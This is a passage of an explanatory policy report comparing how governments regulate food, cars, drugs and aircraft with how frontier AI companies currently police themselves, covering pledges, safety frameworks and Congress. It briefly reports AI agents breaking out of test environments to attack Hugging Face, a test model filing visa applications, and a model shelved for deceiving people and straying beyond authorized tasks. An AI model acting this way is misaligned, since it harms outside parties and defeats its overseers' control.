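# Who should set the safety limits for powerful AI: governments or the companies that build it, compared with food, cars and other regulated products

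## The question, and the jobs any product safety system has to do

In the United States, the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They choose the tests, run most of them, judge the results and set the release date. No federal law requires them to get permission first. Critics in Congress, universities and advocacy groups say that no maker of food, cars, drugs or aircraft has that freedom, and they want a public authority that can examine a risky model and hold it back.

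Some company heads say much the same. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in June 2026 for binding regulation like that for cars, airplanes and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, prefers a "lighter touch" because he thinks the world should accept some bad outcomes to get the technology's benefits. The Trump administration has mostly asked the companies to police themselves.

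Much of the critics' argument depends on the comparison with other products, which is vaguer than it sounds because American law regulates food, cars, drugs and aircraft in four different ways. Companies can put new cars and most new foods on sale without any official's approval.

### What a frontier model is, and what people fear from it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on frontier models. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. California's law, for instance, sets the threshold at 10^26 calculations.

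Frontier AI models are general-purpose, which matters for safety rules. The maker of a toaster knows roughly what customers will do with it, but a frontier model can draft a wedding speech, find a flaw in a bank's software or explain a laboratory procedure. Other firms also build products on top of these models, and those products inherit the models' strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic argued in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) that rules for a single sector or use fit these systems badly for this reason. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out tasks of many steps, such as filling in forms or running code, with little human prompting.

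Four dangers recur in proposals for regulation. A model can break into computer systems, either because a criminal directs it to or because an agent oversteps its task. A model can help people without expert training make a biological weapon. Developers can lose control of a system, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down. And models can help build more capable successors faster than people can check them, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

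The cyberattacks have already begun. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as CNA reported in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. OpenAI and other firms then disclosed more such breakouts, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The case for acting on the other three dangers relies more on tests and forecasts, and people disagree widely about how likely those dangers are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the race to build superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability) to Russian roulette, as WPXI reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

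How much people share that fear affects which product's regulation they think AI should follow. Food and car regulators let most products onto the market, watch for failures and then correct them. That works if a failure is small enough to learn from. Anyone who thinks the first serious failure of an AI system might be irreversible will want checks before release, as with drugs and aircraft.

### Five jobs

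However a country regulates a dangerous product, five jobs need doing.

1. Somebody sets the safety limit: a stated level of danger beyond which nobody may build, sell or use the product without further safeguards. Examples are a maximum amount of lead in bottled water, or a maximum force on a crash dummy's chest.
2. Somebody produces the evidence that a particular product stays within the limit. This covers who runs the tests, who pays for them and who may see the raw results.
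3. Somebody permits sale. Under pre-market approval, a public authority has to review the evidence and say yes before the product reaches customers. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the public standard, and the authority checks afterwards.
4. Somebody investigates failures and decides whether they call for a recall, which means withdrawing or repairing products already on the market.
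5. Somebody compensates victims. Usually this happens through liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts enforce after the event. Insurers and public funds sometimes take a share.

Most industries divide these jobs among different people. The maker of a product nearly always knows it best, which is a reason to let the maker gather the evidence. But because the maker also profits from a favourable verdict, there is reason to let somebody else set the limit or make the final decision. Officials have a bias too, because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notices a useful product they delayed.

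The table shows who does what in the United States. Among the federal bodies in it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers drugs and most food, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers aircraft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

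| Job | Food | Cars | Drugs | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | FDA; Agriculture Department for meat and poultry | NHTSA | FDA | FAA | Each company |
| Producing evidence | Producer; federal and state inspectors visit plants | Maker; NHTSA tests some cars itself | Maker, in trials under FDA rules | Maker, under FAA supervision | Company, with outside evaluators it chooses; CAISI by agreement |
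| Permitting sale | Nobody, for most foods; federal inspectors, for meat and poultry | Nobody: the maker certifies its own cars | FDA | FAA | The company |
| Investigating failures | FDA, Agriculture Department and public health agencies | Maker and NHTSA | Maker and FDA | National Transportation Safety Board, with the FAA | Mainly the company |
| Compensating victims | Producer, through the courts | Maker, through the courts; drivers' insurers | Maker, through the courts; a federal fund for most vaccines | Airline and maker, through the courts and insurers | Company, through the courts, with few precedents |

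A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and an airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Ford needs no such approval for a new car and can sell it after certifying that it meets federal standards. Most packaged food also goes on sale without prior approval. A car company, like an AI company, therefore decides for itself when its product is ready.

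Cars and AI differ in who sets the safety limit. Ford certifies its cars against standards that NHTSA wrote, and NHTSA crash-tests cars, publishes the data and can force a recall. An AI company measures its model against a safety framework, a document in which the company itself sets out which dangers it tests for, what results would count as too dangerous and what it would then do. The company can revise this document. It can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, is currently a weak check on the companies, with no permanent director and $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

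Regulating AI like cars would therefore let the company decide whether to release a product, but not set its safety limits. Regulating it like drugs would take both decisions away from the company. Amodei's list of cars, airplanes and drugs includes both arrangements, though his preferred model, the FAA, is the stricter kind. Anthropic's 2024 paper cited food, medicine, automobiles and aerospace to show that industry-wide testing is normal. Such testing is normal, but that doesn't settle who should do it or what happens to a product that fails.

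AI also fits the table awkwardly because it can do serious harm before it is sold. Drugs and cars do most of their harm after sale, but several of the AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing. One of Anthropic's test models filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website between May and August, and the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was also under test. A rule requiring approval before sale would have come too late to prevent either incident. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

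### The range of answers

Pure self-regulation, at one end of the debate, means that companies write, apply and police their own safety rules, alone or together. Few people now defend it without qualification. Libertarian groups such as the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute come closest. They have argued for years that licensing delays useful products and protects large firms from small rivals, and that existing law can deal with harm once it occurs.

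The Trump administration started near that end and has shifted its position since. In September 2026 Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" as six companies signed a voluntary safety accord. He called the accord "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Ten days later Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, and Trump's new AI task force declared that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. The task force named no penalty for failing to report (Curi, Caputo and Fried 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

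Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force and talks about AI much as a car regulator might. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of models that hack websites, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Yet by mid-November task force officials were urging agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, hoping companies would report more of them. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report by Shorouk News that drew on Bloomberg, described this as a shift from threats to incentives. Of the five jobs, the administration leaves setting the limit and deciding on release to the companies, claims a part in investigating failures, and has not decided who should pay.

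The heads of the AI companies disagree about regulation. Amodei wants binding rules. In a June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI proposed CAISI as the main federal overseer. The Los Angeles Times columnist thinks the industry welcomes only regulation that it has designed. He doubts that CAISI could be independent, since nearly every AI company belongs to a standards consortium run by CAISI's parent institute. He worries about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Consortium membership is weak evidence that capture has happened, but it does show how close the industry and the regulator already are. Anthropic itself warned in 2024 that a rich AI company could capture almost any form of policy.

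Others go further and want the law to require outside checks of the companies' work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, supports compulsory audits of every frontier developer. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety rules, wants more than audits. He told Canadian members of Parliament that a company should have to show independent, government-appointed experts that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The FDA applies a similar test to drugs.

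Members of Congress are spread along most of this range, and party doesn't reliably predict where they stand. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with its emergency stop power, and Democrats have co-sponsored it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want victims of hacking by AI agents to be able to sue. At the far end, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Their proposal comes closest to a licensing agency, a public body that must approve a model before anyone may release it, or perhaps even train it. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that launched a seven-figure campaign in December, wants all frontier development to stop while Congress writes the rules.

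Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, holds a view that does not fit on this line. She argues that longstanding law, including product liability, already applies to AI companies, and that officials should enforce it before they write new rules. Watchdog groups tend to want enforcement and new rules together. The Tech Oversight Project has asked Democrats for both hearings with technology executives and legislation.

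### The politics in December 2026

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises under two presidents. In 2023 the leading companies promised the Biden administration that they would share safety information and follow its testing guidelines. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The September accord followed, and on 4 October he announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

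In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 by 1 December, and they will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centers, which many voters resent for their effect on electricity bills, so the result is weaker evidence of concern about model safety than it seems. In a September AP-NORC poll that asked about AI more directly, 64% of Americans said it was developing too fast.

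The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. They have not agreed on what a law should contain or how far it should override state laws on the same subject, which is known as preemption. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), thinks a broad override of state AI laws is unlikely because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may add to.

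Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on the December count Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Trump's task force has 120 days from its creation to recommend how to oversee AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, a few weeks into the new session.

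## Why a company's own verdict on its product is doubted

In two articles from 2026, Lina Khan and Gabriela Ramos argued that the public should put little weight on an AI company's opinion of its own model. Khan, the former Federal Trade Commission chair, wrote that leaving regulation to the AI companies would be "a clear mistake". Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, wrote that companies which profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks or decide how much risk a society accepts.

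Khan and Ramos were both answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked for frontier development to slow down until developers can credibly control their models. He proposed independent evaluators embedded in the companies, common safety standards through a new organization, and international cooperation that includes China. Khan took this as a plan for the companies to police themselves while the government grants an antitrust exemption and talks to Beijing. That summary is harsh, because Amodei had called for binding rules in June and, according to a column in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, also proposed more government authority over especially dangerous uses of AI. Ramos welcomed a slowdown but wanted governments to call it, because people would suspect the industry's motives if it ran the slowdown itself.

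The argument against trusting a company's verdict on its own AI model would hold even if every AI executive were honest. Its premises are that the harm from a bad model falls mostly on people outside the company, the company holds the evidence, it loses ground to rivals if it delays, and investors reward it for releasing the model.

### The four premises

The column in The National traces the point about outsiders to Arthur Cecil Pigou, a British economist who wrote about industrial pollution more than a century ago. The factory owner kept the profits while the neighbours breathed the smoke. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and AI companies have already caused some. During a test, OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test but had to deal with the intrusion.

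A company that would pay for only part of the harm from an accident can have a financial reason to release a product too early. Suppose a company can release a model today or spend three more months on safety work. Waiting would cost it $200 million in lost revenue and cut the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point, which would save society $500 million on average. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, because many victims could not prove their case or because the bill would bankrupt it first, waiting would save it only $50 million on average. That is less than the $200 million it would lose, so it releases the model today.

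If it alone had to delay, the company would wait only if it expected to bear at least 40% of the harm, since 40% of $500 million is $200 million, the cost of the delay. It might also wait if its rivals had to. In the last row of the table, a rule holds back every company, so this one loses fewer customers and the delay costs it only $40 million.

| Situation | Cost of waiting to the company | Harm avoided, on average | Company's share of that | What the company does |
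|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bears a tenth of the harm | $200 million | $500 million | $50 million | Releases |
| It bears half of the harm | $200 million | $500 million | $250 million | Waits |
| It bears a tenth, and rivals must wait too | $40 million | $500 million | $50 million | Waits |

The company's $200 million loss is only a rough measure of what the delay would cost society. Some of that money would go to a competitor, which is no loss to society, but customers would go three months without a better model, which they may value at more than they would have paid for it. The right decision also depends heavily on the accident estimate. If waiting cut the chance of an accident by only 0.2 percentage points, the delay would save $100 million on average, and releasing the model without delay would be right for society as well.

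Outsiders can seldom tell which of those estimates is nearer the truth, because the company holds the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessors work from public information, which rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. When a company does let assessors in, it does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and whether anyone publishes the findings. The paper accepts that companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential, which is partly why it calls for auditors with secure access, not just more public disclosure.

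Knowledge inside a company doesn't always reach the people who make the decisions. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face attack. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. Without those emails, outsiders would have had no way to know that staff had warned the executives.

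Competition puts companies that wait at a greater disadvantage. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of current AI governance, rivals can undercut any company that spends on safety, so when one lab lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. Some companies' policies already allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so a model can pass because another company already sells one that is about as dangerous. Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, argued in Persuasion (2026) that developers are responding rationally to bad incentives, each telling itself that "If I don't build it, someone else will."

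A rule that binds everyone removes much of this pressure, and the columnist in The National thinks that is one reason the companies ask for rules. They could also agree among themselves to hold back, but Ramos points out that antitrust law may stop them, since it normally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output.

The evidence that investors reward release is thinner. Ramos notes that returns on AI investment have not yet justified the cash spent on each round of training, which gives companies a reason to want revenue quickly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, but it warned buyers in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", so investors have some reason to fear accidents too. There is better evidence that few companies have strong internal defences against commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues compared 12 companies'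 frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Seven frameworks gave internal auditors no role, and only Anthropic's described in any detail a post like an executive risk officer. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

People also suspect the companies of both understating and exaggerating the dangers of their products. Khan worries that they will play danger down, as she says Meta did. Meta set up self-governance schemes from around 2018, and almost a decade later jury trials revealed that it had been concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Other critics accuse AI companies of playing danger up, because a frightening model sounds powerful, which helps sales, and because an established firm can afford rules that might put a small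 rival out of business. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, an opinionated newsletter article, accused Anthropic of selling regulatory capture after two former White House officials urged Congress to require independent audits of AI developers. Ramos raises a milder suspicion, that Amodei may be trying to head off government regulation by proposing something gentler.

The charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products is hard to test, because a company that sincerely feared its product would ask for much the same rules. Either way, a company's statements about danger are weak evidence by themselves, and outsiders can learn more from a decision that costs it money.

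### What happened in other industries

The best-known case of an industry judging its own product is tobacco. In January 1954, with studies linking smoking to lung cancer in the news, American cigarette makers bought space in more than 400 newspapers for "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They called their customers' health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The committee had a scientific advisory board, gave grants to university scientists, and lasted under a later name until the late 1990s. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had used it in a decades-long fraud to prolong a controversy about smoking and disease, while their own documents showed they knew that smoking caused disease.

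*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, examined 106 reviews from the later dispute over passive smoking. Of the reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The reviews' quality, subject and year of publication did not explain the gap.

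Cigarettes are an extreme comparison, since they kill people who use them as intended. Drugs are a better test of ordinary conflicts of interest, because they often work and are strictly regulated. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they were no worse on the usual checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

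A company can run a sound trial and still bias the result in its own favor. For example, it can compare its product with a weak rival treatment or choose which outcomes to emphasize. An AI company makes similar choices when it decides which dangers to test for and how hard to try to make the model show them.

Trial results can also go unpublished. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 company trials registered with the FDA, covering 12,564 patients, and looked for each one in the medical journals. FDA reviewers had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. Turner's team could not tell how far the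 sponsors were responsible and how far the journals were. They could make the comparison only because companies had to file every trial with the FDA, whatever the result, and no federal official holds a similarly complete file for an AI model.

Promises by a whole industry have a mixed record. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme under which member companies pledged to follow codes on pollution and safety. For more than a decade after the programme began, the association had no outside inspectors and did not punish members who fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used the federal register of toxic releases to follow thousands of chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, comparing each plant's emissions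 with those expected for its size and type of business. Member companies started out dirtier than non-members and improved no faster. By some measures, they improved more slowly.

Companies with bad records may have had the most to gain from joining, so a simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They estimated that plants in the programme raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it. Neither study covers the years after the association began requiring independent certification. Both also measured routine pollution, and a programme could be better at preventing disasters like Bhopal.

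American nuclear operators did much better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every plant and grade it. The institute shows the grades to the assembled chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses the plant's boss in front of the others. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with a large improvement in how the plants ran. He also stresses that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal licensing agency, stood behind it, so an operator that ignored the institute could expect trouble from the commission.

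The nuclear operators also knew that one more serious accident could end the whole industry, and most of them had regional monopolies at the time, so they did not compete for customers. AI companies may come to share that fear, but they compete fiercely and no licensing agency backs their agreements.

### What AI companies promised and what they did

The first big set of AI promises, the White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contained eight. Companies agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (known as red-teaming), with outside help, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would guard unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-made images and sound, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and build AI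 that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. The promises covered only models more powerful than the company's best existing one, and were to last until regulation on the same issues replaced them. Sixteen companies signed, and nobody was assigned to check whether they did what they had promised.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. Companies scored 53% on average, from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

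These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have kept a promise, especially on security, without publishing the proof. Other scores are too high, since many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound because they made no such products. The promises were worded so loosely that the two people who scored each item disagreed about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the pledge. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten, but the companies that joined may already have been more careful.

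From 2024, companies moved their promises into their own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising in a young field. But a company that adopted all the best practices already found among its competitors would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore consists of promises that another AI company has already made.

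The Future of Life Institute's index looks at companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are best read as the opinion of informed critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns against AI risk, that several of its graders share its worries, and that four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Mistral complained that the method penalizes firms that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards.

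One finding in the index depends much less on anyone's grading. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause on their own if their models came near certain danger levels, and all four have since weakened or dropped the pledge. Sabina Nong, who led the index's research, describes the changes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause whatever anyone else did, but under the latest one it will only consider pausing if its competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta removed their pledges altogether. The argument about rivals predicts this. The companies would presumably reply that a lone pause achieves little when others carry on, and they have a point if a rival's model could cause the same accident.

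Readers of these frameworks may not notice such changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions of the frameworks and compared the changes with the companies' own accounts of them. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Of the material changes, 64% did not appear clearly in the company's account, and 30% did not appear even when vague mentions were counted. Companies left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each revision to its main policy, while xAI has published no account of its revisions.

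Zhu's figures need some care. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the items individually, and no second person coded them independently. Weakening a commitment can also be a sensible way to correct a badly designed one, but outsiders can't tell a correction from a retreat without a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

The newest promises are those in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the accord that Trump called "morally binding". He signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Amodei and five other technology executives: Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

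1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the fixes happen.

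The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The external auditor and the board committee fill gaps, because few frameworks had anything like them. But the four layers don't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. The reports go to the company's own board, whereas the 2023 signers had at least promised to publish some of their test results. Companies that didn't sign, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, have no obligations under the agreement. Some of the executives had come to the summit asking for slower development, but the four layers don't address pace.

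The White House also did not announce any means of enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who broadly likes the accord, suggests in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that it might pursue a signer that breaks its word. However, according to Duball, the commission was not among the agencies Trump listed when he named those he expected to deal with AI wrongdoing. Londoño also notes that each company picks its own auditor and that the government's role remains undecided.

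### What can be said for the companies

Trump gave a simple defence of self-regulation after the signing, telling reporters that the models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The companies do know the most about their models, because they built them and can see inside them. Their engineers often notice a new ability or fault before anyone else could. An official with a few weeks and a small staff may misjudge a model in either direction, and a needless delay can also harm people if the model would have helped doctors or caught software flaws.

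But a company can supply that knowledge without also judging its own product. Drug companies ran the antidepressant trials that Turner studied, but FDA reviewers, who had the full set of results, reached a less favorable conclusion than the journal articles did. A similar arrangement for AI would need officials who can understand the results, and the US government currently has few of them.

A company with a bad reputation can also lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when recruitment or relations with regulators are at stake. More than half of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index now answer its survey, after showing little or no interest at first, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework. But a company's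 reputation suffers only for what people find out about, and the damage may be small. Anthropic kept its first place and its C+ in the edition that criticized it for loosening its pause pledge.

The strongest evidence for the companies is that they have sometimes held a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and write working attacks on them, for as little as $50 a run. Instead of releasing it publicly, Anthropic gave it to a group of partners, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that they could repair the flaws first. No law required this, and Anthropic gave up the sales that a general launch would have brought. The decision suggests that companies do not always release whatever they can sell.

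Guirado objects that one company decided alone how dangerous the model was, who would get early protection from it and what the public would hear. A few weeks later it emerged that unauthorized users had gained access, so holding back the launch had not fully contained the model. People who think AI companies exaggerate will also notice that calling a model too dangerous to sell helps advertise it.

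The restraint was also fairly short. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP news agency story that refers to Mythos, dates the government's block on foreign access to 12 June and its lifting to 30 June. Anthropic and the government disagreed about who could safely have much the same technology. The government's objection concerned foreigners, so the episode does not show that officials judge safety in general better than the company.

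A second case came in September, when OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

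GPT-6.1 is in some ways better evidence than Mythos, because deception and disobedience are poor selling points. But an untrustworthy agent is also a bad product, and customers would have complained to OpenAI about it. The company bore much more of that harm than it would of, say, a biological attack by a stranger using its model. That puts the case closer to the row of the invented example in which the company waits. The timing also makes OpenAI's motives hard to judge. The report came out the day before the White House signing, at a time when the Hugging Face attack had made every AI company look careless.

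Mythos and GPT-6.1 show that internal tests can stop a launch, at least at two companies. Outsiders don't know how often a company has tested a model, found something worrying and released it anyway, because they have no list of such decisions. An aviation regulator can count the designs it has rejected and approved, and can review the approvals after a crash.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI had written the standard that the earlier model failed, and it also decided that the later one was ready.

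## Who decides how much risk is too much

OpenAI could also have lowered the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Car makers and juice companies have less freedom to do this, though they write more of their own safety rules than most people think. American regulators decide how much risk is too much in three ways. An official may set a number, Congress may write a general test that officials apply to each product, or the producer may write its own safety plan, which an official then checks. For frontier AI, lawmakers have mostly chosen company-written plans, but they have given officials much less power over them than food inspectors have over food companies' plans.

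### Numbers and general tests

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, NHTSA's rule on protecting people in a crash, sets fixed limits. Testers run a car into a rigid barrier with dummies in the front seats. The chest of the dummy representing an average man may not compress by more than 63 millimetres, and the force along each thigh may not exceed 10 kilonewtons. Sensors take the readings, so Ford's engineers and NHTSA's should get much the same answer. Congress required such standards in 1966, telling the agency to make them "practicable" and "stated in objective terms".

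"Practicable" means that the limit is a compromise between safety and cost. NHTSA could require cars to protect people better in crashes, but cars would cost more, so its economists estimate how many deaths a rule would prevent and value each one at more than $13 million. Limits on lead in water are a similar compromise. The Environmental Protection Agency's health goal for lead in drinking water is zero, but the FDA allows five parts per billion in bottled water, a level bottlers can easily meet. Tap water utilities have to take extra steps only above 15 parts per billion, because many of them still have lead pipes.

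Congress wrote a general test for food additives in 1958. Before a company may use a new additive, the FDA must find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from the intended use. The company submits its studies, and FDA scientists usually take the highest dose that did animals no harm and divide it by 100, because people may be more sensitive than the animals and some people are more sensitive than others. If rats stayed healthy on 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the safe daily amount for people would be 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 350 milligrams for an adult who weighs 70 kilograms. If heavy consumers would eat more than that, the FDA can restrict the additive to fewer foods or refuse it. An exemption lets food companies make the judgement themselves for ingredients that experts generally recognize as safe.

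Congress left the FDA's scientists no discretion over food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. The law forbids the agency to approve them, and a similar clause covers colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency's scientists thought that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

A general test is attractive for AI because it can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. But it needs an official with the knowledge and authority to apply it, and American law gives no official that job for frontier models.

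### Plans that producers write

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP, began in the 1960s, when the food company Pillsbury was making meals for astronauts with NASA and the US Army. Pillsbury found that it would have to use up most of a batch in testing to be sure the rest was free of germs. So it identified and controlled the steps in production where germs could get in or survive. The FDA required HACCP plans for seafood in 1995 and for juice in 2001. The Agriculture Department did the same for meat and poultry in 1996, three years after undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed four children.

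An apple juice company would write its plan roughly as follows.

1. It lists the hazards. Apples that touched manure may carry the dangerous bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7, and rotten apples contain patulin, a toxin from mould.
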